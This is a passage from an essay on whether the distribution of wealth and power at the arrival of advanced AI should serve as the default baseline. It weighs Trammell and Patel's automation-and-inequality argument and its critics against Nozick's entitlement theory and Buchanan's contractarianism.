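# Should the distribution of wealth and power at the arrival of advanced AI be the default?

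## What it would mean to treat the present distribution as the default

Many proposals for a world with advanced AI assume that people will enter it with what they already have. Shareholders keep their shares, governments keep their territory and armies, households keep their homes and debts, and whatever AI adds comes on top. Anyone who wants a different arrangement must then win the consent of those who would lose by it. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether existing possessions deserve this protection, mostly with land, inheritance and taxes in mind. The question has become more pressing because several economists and writers think that replacing human work with machines could keep people in the same relative positions for a very long time.

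The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work that people do now, including research. The existing distribution is who holds what property, claims to income, legal rights and political power when that period begins. Holdings are what a person, firm or state owns or controls.

Suppose that some years into the transition, almost all income goes to the owners of robots and data centres, and a legislature is considering a bill to tax those owners and pay an income to everyone else. The owners object that the bill takes what is theirs. Its supporters answer that nobody agreed to give the output of an automated economy to whoever happened to own the machines at the start. The two sides may agree on every fact about the tax and still disagree about whether it takes anything away, because they judge it against different baselines.

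A baseline is the state of affairs from which people measure gains and losses, and which remains in place if they reach no agreement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off than at the baseline. Under a unanimity rule, a change needs the consent of everyone affected. If people vote for their own interests, only Pareto improvements pass, though the winners from a change can sometimes compensate the losers in return for their consent.

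A rule that allows only changes everyone agrees to entrenches whichever division came first, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose A holds 60 units of wealth and B holds 20. If B proposes that each should have 40, A refuses because he would lose 20, and the division stays as it was. If they had started with 40 each and A had proposed 60 and 20, B would have refused, and the division would have stayed equal. The rule's defenders can fairly say that nobody has grounds to complain about a change everybody agreed to, but B's complaint in the first case is that A blocked a change. Defending the rule therefore takes a separate argument for the starting division. The economist James Buchanan offered one, which is that agreement has to start from what exists.

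The starting distribution also affects the outcome of bargains that benefit everyone. Suppose that A and B can raise their total from 80 to 100 by cooperating, and that they split the gain of 20 equally. If A starts with 60 and B with 20, A ends with 70 and B with 30. If each had started with 40, the same split would leave both with 50.

### The floor, the shares and the rules

People who want the existing distribution to be the default want to protect different things. Some want to protect a floor, so that nobody ends up with less, in absolute terms, than they have now. Others want to protect shares, so that each party keeps its present proportion of the total as the total grows. Others want to protect the rules, so that present law and institutions stay in force until people change them by the procedures those institutions lay down.

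In an economy that barely grows, the floor and the shares come to nearly the same thing, because if A keeps 60 out of a total of about 80, A also keeps about three quarters of the total. They differ when the economy grows a lot. If machines that build machines drove the economy, the total might rise from 80 to 1,000. A floor of 60 would then guarantee A only 6 percent of the total, while keeping a three-quarters share would give A 750.

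| Case | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing distribution, total 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Total 100, gain split equally | 70 | 30 |
| Total 100, gain split equally from a baseline of 40 each | 50 | 50 |
| Total 1,000, gain split equally | 520 | 480 |
| Total 1,000, present shares kept | 750 | 250 |

If the gain is split equally, A stays 40 units ahead, but A's share of the total falls from 75 percent to 52. If A and B keep their shares, the gap between them widens to 500. The floor alone requires less than either arrangement, because any division that leaves A at least 60 and B at least 20 satisfies it, even one that gives B 940. A protected floor therefore matters little after large growth. Somebody who thinks A got the original 60 unfairly could let A keep it and still argue about the other 920. Protecting shares preserves the original inequality in full, so every objection to how it arose still applies.

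A veto gives A more than a guaranteed minimum. Under a unanimity rule, A can refuse an equal split of the gain and hold out for 750, and whether the threat works depends on which of the two is better able to wait. It also matters whether the baseline is fixed or changes over time. If the fallback is 60 and 20 for ever, A gives up 460 by refusing the equal split. But if A's holdings would grow without B's cooperation, because A owns machines that need no workers, the fallback is whatever the two would come to hold under present property law without an agreement. If both holdings grew at the same rate, that fallback would be 750 and 250, and a promise that nobody will do worse than the baseline would guarantee each of them their present share of the total.

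Protecting the existing rules can disadvantage the rich. Under present law in most countries, the legislature can tax wealth, limit inheritance and amend property law, usually by a majority. Anyone who defends the rules must therefore accept a wealth tax that the legislature passes properly. An owner who invokes existing law to oppose such a tax is defending the existing shares of wealth rather than the rules.

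### Why the starting point could last

Fortunes have generally not lasted. Heirs spend them, wars destroy them, and people who start with nothing but their labour have been able to earn their way up. If that continued, a bad baseline would do limited harm, because its effects would fade. The most discussed argument that they would stop fading is in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. It reworks Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which held that without strong redistribution inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, since the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past and will probably be right about the future.

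Trammell and Patel explain the past by how capital and labour work together. Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors or the equipment in a factory. A worker with two hands gets less use out of a third hammer than out of the first two. So when one owner accumulates capital, she adds to her own income but lowers the return that every other owner earns. She also raises wages, because an hour of work is worth more when there is more equipment. If capital is nearly useless without labour, the fall in returns outweighs the growth in quantity, and owners as a group end up with less. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own all the oases in a desert. Each can profit by digging a new one, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and the benefit goes to those who drink it.

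Economists call inputs of this kind gross complements. As long as capital and labour are complements, accumulation by the rich corrects itself and capital's share of national income stays within bounds. In developed countries, that share has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found, robustly for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They add that if it did, growth in economies at the technological frontier should have been accelerating for centuries, but it has been fairly steady.

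Advanced AI and robotics would turn capital and labour into gross substitutes. Once machines can do everything that workers do, an extra robot does not need an extra worker, so robots stay useful as they multiply. As capital accumulates, its returns fall too little to offset its growth, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards one. This ends the correction through wages, but only if automation is complete. If people remained a bottleneck for some important goods, demand for their work could soar and labour's share could even rise. The argument is about shares of income, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms.

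They estimate how unequal incomes would become using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (The essay first gave 0.83 for wealth; Trammell corrected it in January 2026, after the bank UBS took the report behind that figure offline.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income rose to 100%.

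But people own different assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Stocks should do much better, and the wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that Americans hold, while the bottom half owns 1 percent. That puts the Gini coefficient for shareholdings above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income after full automation could be perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

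On their account, inequality would stabilise at that high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same rate of return. A progressive tax or spendthrift heirs would break one of these conditions and narrow the gaps. Unequal saving and unequal returns would widen them without limit.

Saving is the simpler case. When nearly all income comes from capital, anyone who persistently saves more of it than others grows richer relative to them, whatever their reason for saving. If A and B both earn 30 percent a year on their wealth, and A saves nine tenths of that income while B saves six tenths, A's wealth grows by 27 percent a year and B's by 18. Over twenty years, A's share of their combined wealth rises from 75 percent to about 93. Nobody has broken a contract or taken anything from B, who is also far richer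 than before. In this case, keeping present property rules without redistributive taxes would leave A with more than a guarantee of A's present share would.

The gap in returns comes largely from private markets. Small new firms that grow very fast account for much of each year's growth, and while they remain private, only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by the time of the essay. Following earlier research, Trammell and Patel attribute the change to the growing importance of intangible assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which lose value when a firm describes them in public. Large investors, unlike small savers, can afford to investigate such firms. These fast-growing firms have also made new people rich, because their founders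 often started with little, but this will stop when the entrepreneurs are machines that someone already owns.

Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. Once labour is no longer scarce, they lose that advantage, and each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person. Natural resources would help some countries, but income from them makes up only about 5 percent of world income.

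Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically those who saved most and invested for the very long run. They see a global, steeply progressive tax on capital as the remedy. Under a unanimity rule that starts from the existing distribution, such a tax would need the consent of the people it is meant to restrain.

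A year earlier, L Rudolf L (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) L Rudolf L starts from the limits on what money can buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it decisively, because outstanding people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. L Rudolf L argues that AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the computing power could copy the best AI researcher as often as they like, so money would turn directly into results and newcomers would lose the one resource that let them beat the rich.

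The same change weakens the reasons that states have had to care for their people. An industrial state needed educated workers and obedient soldiers, who could force concessions by striking or mutinying. A state that runs on AI needs neither group. L Rudolf L also doubts that anyone will deliberately reduce wealth inequality, citing the historian Walter Scheidel's finding in *The Great Leveler* that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. The best outcome on this view resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone lives well and a person's importance depends on what an ancestor owned or did before advanced AI arrived. History is weaker evidence here than L Rudolf L suggests, since no past government could tax an economy that grows without its citizens' work.

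### Doubts about the economics, and Trammell's answers

Economists first challenged the model's premises. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputed both that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Trammell conceded some of the point about the tax. A note to the essay, which credits the economist Tom Holden for pressing the point, limits the claim to inequality in wealth and pre-tax income. A consumption tax could also equalise what people have left to spend, though it would not change who owns the machines.

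Labour's share got a longer answer in March 2026. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, questioned the premise of full automation that he and Patel had adopted. Some goods are what he calls human-intrinsic: part of what people want from a concert is that people perform it, however well a robot could play. Even a mild taste of this kind can keep labour's share high. He writes a person's satisfaction as

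u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of goods that machines provide and L the quantity that people provide. Machine goods can bring up to ten units of satisfaction and human ones only one. But L is limited by the number of people while K can grow without end, and once K is large each doubling of it cuts the value of a further unit by more than half. Prices follow those values. With one unit of each, labour receives one eleventh of all spending; with ten units of machine goods and still one of labour, it receives nearly 99 percent.

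Trammell still thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, but more slowly. The formula treats machine goods as a single good that people tire of, whereas inventors keep adding new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. And wealth will concentrate among people who never tire of accumulating it, so their tastes will come to determine most spending. Trammell says these arguments vary in rigour, and the historical analogies do rely on a world in which machines could not yet replace people. Whether he is right matters less for the question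 of the baseline than it might seem. If the fortunes of a few star performers were all that kept labour's share positive, everyone else would still depend on what they owned or what others transferred to them.

Trammell has become more hopeful about private markets. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he pointed out that private firms make up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies above a very small size, and that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to go public before long. He guessed that investing would keep getting easier for ordinary people, as it long has. If so, returns would differ less between rich and poor than the essay suggested. The wealth gap would still widen because people save at different rates and some have nothing to invest.

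### Would governments, property and human control survive?

Other critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that the conditions it assumes will hold. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander lists reasons why today's fortunes might not persist. AI might kill everyone. Very capable and benevolent AI might make property relations meaningless, though Alexander doubts that companies or governments would build AI to follow its own moral judgement instead of theirs. Governments might also tax the fortunes, which he finds "pretty likely" because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth may feel differently about immortal billionaires who do no work.

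Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Trammell and Patel within days of their essay, in *Dos Capital*. He listed premises they had left unstated, including that humanity survives and thrives, that humans rather than AIs hold most of the capital and can still make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. He accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises as "basic math" but sees little reason to grant them. If the law lets AIs own property, he argues, they will invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, but if the law forbids it, an economy run by AIs will have trouble functioning. In a comment under the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero rather than pass to the heirs of today's rich.

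These doubts affect the baseline differently. If AI escapes human control, people no longer decide the distribution. If property law breaks down while people remain in charge, somebody has to write new law, and the old holdings become one possible baseline among several, favored only if their former owners have a claim to them as a matter of justice. If governments survive and can tax, the dispute in the imagined legislature arises almost exactly as described. Zvi expects massive redistribution as long as democratic control of capital lasts. If it doesn't last, he expects whoever holds power to decide.

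Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become politically easier, since states will no longer need to let people keep large rewards to get them to work. But they worry that capital can leave. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes will have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or within a year at a 100 percent return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow all the others together and have nothing to fear from their sanctions. A single government's legal power to tax could then mean little in practice, and protecting the rules would come close to protecting the shares of whoever can move their capital.

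Perhaps none of this matters much, because everyone will have plenty. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026), Alexander called the futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything "a tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance, and joked that even there the unlucky would own a moon in somebody else's galaxy. Zvi would likewise accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people own galaxies. Both would accept great inequality if the poorest lived very well, but Patel finds permanent inequality on that scale hard to justify even then. Zvi does concede one reason to care about shares of wealth, which is that enough wealth turns into power over others. Growth does not dilute that advantage as it diluted A's head start, because a society that becomes a thousand times richer still has only one government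 to influence.

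## Nozick: holdings are just if their history is

In the imagined legislature, the owners of the machines can say that they bought or built them, paid everyone who helped and stole from nobody, so the output is theirs however large a part of the world's income it becomes. The best-known defence of that answer is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, by the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). Nozick argued that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little more. He used his entitlement theory to answer the many people who think a just distribution of wealth requires a larger state. On this theory, holdings are just if people acquired and transferred them justly, whatever pattern they form.

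Nozick disliked the word "distribution" because it suggests that somebody handed things out and may need to correct the shares. He argued that nobody hands out wealth in a free society, just as nobody assigns spouses. People get things from other people, in exchange or as gifts. So he asked of each holding separately how its holder got it.

### Acquisition, transfer and rectification

A principle of justice in acquisition settles how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before. A principle of justice in transfer settles how ownership may pass between people, for example by sale or gift but not by fraud. Rectification is the correction of holdings that derive from breaches of those two principles. If there had never been any breaches, Nozick says, three clauses would determine who is entitled to what:

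1. Anyone who takes an unowned thing in the way that the principle of acquisition allows is entitled to it.
2. Anyone who receives a thing in the way that the principle of transfer allows, from a person entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to anything except through repeated applications of clauses 1 and 2.

A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under it. The definition of entitlement is recursive, so a woman's title to her flat depends on the title of the man who sold it to her, his depends on the builder's, and so on back to whoever first took the land. If the first acquisition and every later transfer were just, she is entitled to the flat, however rich she is and whether or not she deserves it. If somebody along the way seized the land by force, clauses 1 and 2 don't entitle her to the flat, and clause 3 allows no other way to be entitled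 to it.

Nozick compares this with logic. Just as valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions, "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". But he notes that a conclusion is true if somebody could have validly derived it from true premises, even if nobody did, whereas a thief cannot keep his loot by showing that his victims could have given it to him. Likewise, an owner who won control of a market through fraud could not defend his fortune by arguing that he would have won it honestly.

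### Historical and patterned principles

In many theories of justice, the history of a distribution doesn't matter. A utilitarian who prefers whichever distribution contains more happiness needs to know only who ends up with what. If A has ten and B has five, then under such a theory the distribution is equally just when A and B change places. Nozick calls principles of this kind end-result principles, and he thinks few people believe they are all that matters to justice. To judge whether a prisoner's small share is just, we ask whether he committed a crime. Even a socialist who thinks workers are entitled to what they produce is appealing to history. He would object to a distribution with exactly the shape he wants if the owners held what the workers should have.

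A patterned principle makes people's shares vary with some characteristic, such as moral merit, need, effort or usefulness to society. Distribution by moral merit is also historical, since merit depends on what people have done, but distribution by IQ is not. The entitlement theory is historical but not patterned, because people come by things in too many ways to fit a pattern, including wages, bets, inheritance, gifts, interest and returns on investment. Nozick summarizes the theory as "from each as they choose, to each as they are chosen", which he admits is a great simplification.

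Nozick also rejects treating production and distribution as separate questions. In his view, whoever makes something, having bought or contracted for everything that went into it, is entitled to the product, so it has an owner as soon as it exists. This rules out a compromise that seemed possible earlier, when the total grew from 80 to 1,000 and A could keep the original 60 while everyone argued about the other 920. If the people who produced the 920 owned or paid for all the inputs, Nozick would say it already belongs to them.

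### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick's main argument against patterns starts with whatever distribution his opponents favor, say one that gives everyone an equal share. He calls this distribution D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star whom everyone wants to watch, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season a million people come, and each cheerfully drops a quarter into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2.

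If D2 is unjust, somebody must have a complaint. The spectators do not, because they were entitled to their money under D1 and chose to spend it on basketball. The people who stayed at home still have everything D1 gave them. They had no claim on the spectators' quarters before the games, and Nozick sees no way a deal between other people could give them one. So D2 is also just, although it breaks the pattern that made D1 just.

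Nozick argues that the same thing would happen with machines. In a socialist society, he could melt down some of his possessions, build a machine from the metal, and give a weekly philosophy lecture to anyone who cranked the handle. Private ownership of means of production would soon reappear unless the authorities banned what he calls "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern of distribution without continually interfering, either to stop people from giving and trading as they wish or to take back what others have chosen to give them.

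That conclusion is too strong for some patterns, and Nozick concedes that very weak ones may survive free exchange. Peter Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, gives the example of a rule that everyone should have enough income to live on. Such a rule would seldom require large adjustments in a moderately rich society where people start with fair shares. Vallentyne adds that enforcing property rights also takes continual interference, since the police must stop people from using what belongs to others. He thinks the argument really rests on the idea that if people are entitled to what they have and use it without violating anyone's rights, the result must be just.

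### What sound titles would protect at the AI transition

If every holding at the start of the AI transition had a just history, then on the entitlement theory the owners would be entitled to all the returns on those holdings, however unequal the result. In the earlier example, A saved more than B, and A's share of their combined wealth rose from 75 percent to 93 percent. Nozick would see no injustice there, since B never had a claim on A's savings. A Gini coefficient of 0.95, which Trammell and Patel think possible, would not be evidence of injustice either. Nozick says that nobody can tell from figures about rich and poor whether the state should act, because that depends on how the distribution came about.

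Nozick's theory protects shares more than a floor, but it guarantees neither. A is entitled to whatever A's property yields and whatever other people choose to pay A, but may still lose it all on bad investments. A worker whose wages collapse because machines do the job more cheaply has no complaint of justice, since employers were always free to stop hiring him. Nozick discusses a similar case in which a woman turns down one suitor for another who is cleverer and better looking. The rejected man would have done better if his rival had not existed, but neither she nor the rival has wronged him. The main limit on what people can come to own is the Lockean proviso, which forbids taking unowned things in a way that leaves others worse off.

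Nozick's theory gives present law even less protection. If holdings have a just history, a wealth tax that funds anything beyond the tasks of a minimal state takes what belongs to someone, even if a majority passed it by the proper procedure. Nearly every government does far more than that. Someone who wants to protect the existing rules therefore cannot rely on Nozick, whose theory would require the repeal of many of them.

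The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that people in a market receive roughly what their services are worth to others. Nozick points out that the others need money to pay for those services, so the pattern will look arbitrary unless the initial holdings were acceptable or their effects fade over time. For example, if almost anyone would have bought a car from Henry Ford, it hardly matters who had the money when he was selling. But on Trammell and Patel's account, the effects of the initial holdings would grow, so the case for the later holdings would rest on the first ones.

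### What Nozick says about unjust histories

Nozick never claims that actual holdings meet his conditions. Right after stating the three clauses, he says some people have stolen, defrauded and enslaved others, or forcibly kept them from competing. He then asks what anyone should do about these wrongs now. Do the descendants of victims have claims, and against whom? Is it unjust to take something from a person who held it only because of an earlier injustice? How far back should the correction go? Nozick says he knows of no thorough treatment of these questions, and he does not supply one.

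Instead, he describes what a principle of rectification would have to do. It would use the history of past injustices and their consequences, together with the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustices, to identify one or more sets of holdings. If actual holdings match none of these sets, people must bring one of them about. Where the estimate is uncertain, Nozick suggests using a probability distribution and its expected value.

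Suppose A's 60 and B's 20 result from a theft by A's grandfather, and without it each family would now have 40. Rectification then requires A to give B 20. If there is only an even chance that the families would have been equal, and otherwise they would have had 60 and 20 anyway, the expected holdings without the theft are 50 and 30, so the transfer is 10. Now suppose nobody acts, and all holdings grow at the same rate until the total is 1,000. A has 750 and B has 250, but without the theft each would have had 500. A's debt has risen from 20 to 250 in the certain case, and from 10 to 125 in the uncertain one. Returns on just holdings are just, but that principle does not justify returns on holdings that should have belonged to someone else.

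Nobody could carry out this calculation for most societies, so Nozick closes the chapter with a substitute. He supposes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, that the poorest group is the most likely to contain the victims of the worst injustices or their descendants, and that those who gained are mostly among the better off. A rough rule of thumb would then be to arrange society so that whichever group ends up worst off does as well as possible. John Rawls, whose theory Nozick attacks in the same chapter, defended a similar rule as a basic principle of justice. Nozick treats his rule only as a way to approximate repairing past injustices, and he says that this particular version may well be implausible. But he thinks every society needs some workable rule suited to its own history.

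His largest concession is that past injustices might be so great that a more extensive state becomes necessary "in the short run" to correct them, though he writes that introducing "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far. The bill's supporters in the imagined legislature could accept the entire entitlement theory and still vote for the tax on this ground. They would have to agree that the tax should end once those injustices had been corrected. They would also have a reason to act early, because correcting a wrong becomes more expensive as the economy grows.

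Nozick treats institutions more leniently than holdings. He thinks a society's institutions are as just as one can expect if their actual history is unjust but they could have arisen through a just history close to it, and the injustices played no significant part in producing or maintaining them. People may keep institutions that respect individual rights, even if those institutions arose unjustly, while correcting particular holdings. A country could therefore keep the institution of private property and still have to transfer much of that property to different people.

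### Gaps in the theory

Clause 1 refers to a principle of acquisition, but Nozick never states one. He examines John Locke's proposal that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, and finds it hard to apply. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and whether he himself would gain the sea or lose his tomato juice by pouring the juice into the sea. He leaves both questions open and says in the preface that the book contains no precise statement of his three principles. Since every chain of title starts with a first acquisition, we cannot use the theory as he left it to show that any holding that includes natural materials is just.

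Vallentyne describes how much depends on the missing principle. Some libertarians let the first claimant keep everything. Left-libertarians require each claimant to leave enough for everyone else to have an equally valuable share, or to pay the rest of society for the excess. Both groups believe people own themselves and may trade freely, but they would assign the same oil field to very different people.

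Nozick replies that anyone who thinks a community jointly owns its territory must also explain how those particular people came to own it. He adds that raw materials may matter little, citing an estimate by the economist David Friedman that income from unimproved land and untouched raw materials makes up at most 5 percent of national income in the United States. But as Nozick notes, that estimate leaves out how much of today's wealth grew out of such income in the past. A family that sold land and put the money into factories would be counted as an owner of factories.

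Another objection is that the Chamberlain argument seems to presuppose the kind of ownership it is meant to support. Vallentyne credits this point to several early critics, including the philosophers Thomas Nagel and G. A. Cohen. When Nozick asks readers to imagine their favourite distribution, he assumes that people in it fully own their shares and can transfer full ownership to others. But ownership can have limits that pass to the buyer. For example, someone who sells land with a public path across it does not sell the right to close the path.

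To apply this to money, Vallentyne supposes that everyone holds wealth on the condition that anything above 150 percent of the average belongs to the king. If a million spectators and Chamberlain each start with $10,000, the limit is $15,000. After the season Chamberlain has $260,000 and owes the king $245,000. The ticket sales were all voluntary and valid, but the spectators could pass on only the conditional rights they had. A distribution can therefore require continual correction even though every trade was just.

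Nozick anticipated some of this. He asks what people's shares under D1 were for if not to use, and he says in a footnote that any institution restricting what people do with their holdings needs its own justification. But unrestricted ownership also needs a justification, and the basketball story does not give one. He argues separately that patterned principles make other people part-owners of a person's body and labour. That argument has some force against a tax on Chamberlain's wages, but less against a tax on factories that run without workers, since such a tax claims nobody's labour. An owner could reply, though, that he bought the factory with wages he had earned.

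The people who stayed at home may also have more to complain about than Nozick allows. In the same footnote, he considers whether a transfer could change third parties' options, and answers that this would not apply to goods people value purely for their own sake. But money is not such a good, and a fortune large enough to buy influence over a government changes the options of people who never bought a ticket.

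The philosopher Lawrence Davis found problems in the account of rectification. In one of his examples, which Vallentyne discusses, a thief steals something and destroys it. Everyone then seems entitled to what they still hold, so the distribution is just by Nozick's definition. Vallentyne answers that the thief owes compensation, so some of what he still holds belongs by right to the victim.

Davis also argued that restoring the last just position is often impossible. *Rectification and Historic Injustice*, Jason Lee Byas's survey of libertarian views, gives the example of a stolen banana that the thief has already eaten. John Simmons suggests that the victim keeps a right to the closest available substitute, so a thief who has another banana must hand it over. Davis's objection applies less to Nozick's own wording than Davis supposed, because Nozick asks what would have happened without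 the injustice and does not simply demand the return of the old holdings. But answering that question requires far more knowledge than listing the stolen goods.

Full reparations may cost more than a minimal state could pay. Byas cites an estimate that reparations for American slavery alone would come to more than twice the size of the US economy. States have committed many other wrongs by libertarian standards, so the total debt quickly becomes impossible to pay. Anarchists can accept that states should hand over everything they own and close down, but defenders of the minimal state need it to keep running. Byas suggests limiting the state's debts, just as a debtor keeps enough to avoid starvation. Such a limit would be sensible, but many victims would not receive what they are owed under the theory, and the remaining holdings would still not be fully just.

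### Holdings of unknown history

Nobody can trace the history of most holdings. Nozick's three clauses determine what would make a holding just, but not who has to prove it when the evidence has disappeared. Hardly anyone could show a clean title going back to the first acquisition if the burden fell on owners, while nearly everyone would keep what they have if it fell on challengers.

In *Treasure Island*, the economist Anthony de Jasay puts the burden of proof on those who challenge an owner's title, because a challenger needs to find only one flaw in its history, while an owner would have to prove that there are none, which nobody can do. He concludes that possession should stand until someone finds a flaw. But his argument does not rest on the entitlement theory. He thinks that searching for an original just acquisition only pushes the problem further back, and that people need no right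 to own things in the first place. An owner who accepts his presumption can keep the property but cannot also claim, as Nozick's owner does, that its history makes the holding just.

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel take the opposite view. According to de Jasay's attack on their work, Econlib's *Property and its Enemies. Part II. Is Ownership a Myth?*, they ask what moral basis there is for a right to keep one's earnings, and call it a delusion that whoever wants to take those earnings must justify doing so.

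The libertarian Murray Rothbard tried to combine a presumption in favor of current owners with serious rectification of past thefts. As Byas reports, Rothbard treats every title as legitimate until there is a positive reason to doubt it, since otherwise everyone would need the full history of their property. Once a challenger proves a theft, the property returns to the victim or their heirs, even if the present holder is innocent. If no rightful owner can be found, an innocent holder keeps it, but a holder who took part in the theft loses it to whoever claims it next. Rothbard drew radical conclusions from this, including that the heirs of slaves could claim the plantations their ancestors had worked.

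Rothbard's rule works for a plantation because the land is still there. It works less well for shares, which are likely to be the most valuable holdings at the AI transition. Wages that an employer withheld a century ago may have gone into a company, then into its successor, and then into a fund with a million investors. Nobody can match the people who gained to the people who lost. The challenger would fail almost every time, even if much of the wealth came from injustice.

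Suppose a town has 1,000 watches and everyone knows that 300 of them were stolen, but no record shows which. If each challenger must prove a particular theft, all 1,000 holders keep their watches and the victims get nothing. The town could instead tax everyone who has a watch and pay those who have none. That would compensate many of the victims, but honest owners would pay for thefts they didn't commit, and some of the money would go to people who never lost a watch. De Jasay's argument shows why an individual owner should not have to prove that his watch wasn't stolen, but it does not show that the town should ignore the 300 thefts.

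Nozick's rule of thumb is a policy of the second kind, and he attaches a condition that favours supporters of redistribution. He writes that nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments in a particular society until somebody has worked out what rectification requires there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. The owners in the legislature could still keep their machines until someone proved a better title to them, but they would first have to show that rectification could not justify the tax before using the entitlement theory against it.

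## Buchanan: agreement has to start from what exists

The American economist James Buchanan, who won the Nobel Prize in 1986 for treating politics as a form of exchange, offered a defence for owners who cannot trace a clean title to what they have. Unlike Nozick, who asked how people got what they have, Buchanan asked what they could now agree to change. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he declines to describe a good society because he claims no right to impose his preferences on anybody. He counts each person equally and thinks nobody knows a truth about politics that others have to accept. He therefore holds that the only evidence that a change is an improvement is that the people it affects agree to it. In the preface he writes, "We start from here, from where we are", and not from a world whose people have a different history.

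### From fighting to property

Buchanan wanted to explain how people could come to have rights without assuming that they were ever equal or already owned anything. In the book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines two people, A and B, on an island without law. Each can spend effort on producing food, guarding it or stealing the other's. They may differ in strength, skill and scruples, and one may live on better land. Each adjusts to what the other does until neither can gain by dividing their effort differently. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, a term he took from his colleague Winston Bush. They cannot reach it by bargaining, because they can bargain only once they know what each would get without a bargain.

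Guarding and stealing use up effort that could go into producing food. Both people would have more if they guarded and stole less, so both have a reason to accept what Buchanan calls a disarmament contract. At first the contract only limits the fighting. Respect for property is a further step, and the better producer may have to give up some food to get it. Suppose A can grow 20 units of food and B only 3, but B can get 5 by stealing, which leaves A with 14. If they only promised to leave each other's crops alone, B would drop from 5 to 3, so B would refuse. If A first hands over 3 units, A keeps 17 and B has 6, so both do better.

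Buchanan thinks people acquire a right to what they produce only when others agree to respect it, and some redistribution may have to come before that agreement. This puts him much further from Nozick than their shared dislike of large governments suggests. It also makes the first contract depend on what each side can do to the other, and Buchanan accepts that the contract may be one of slavery if the gap in strength is wide enough.

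Two people can enforce a contract themselves, since each knows that cheating would restart the fight. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so everyone is tempted to cheat. The members appoint an enforcer, the state. Buchanan compares it to a referee two boys choose for a game of marbles. The referee enforces the rules, but he doesn't decide what they are or how many marbles each boy brings. For Buchanan, anyone who says the state defines property rights is confusing the referee with the players. He calls this enforcer the protective state and distinguishes it from the productive state, which provides public goods through a legislature, under voting rules that people agreed on beforehand.

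### Judging the existing order as a current contract

Nobody now alive signed a contract of this kind. In the fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan concedes that a promise by their ancestors would probably not bind people today, and that governments and private citizens may have broken the terms many times. But he thinks the existing order differs from every alternative because it already exists. People can only choose between it and possible alternatives, and any improvement has to start from the present rules. He therefore proposes to evaluate those rules as if people had just agreed to them in a contract, whatever their history.

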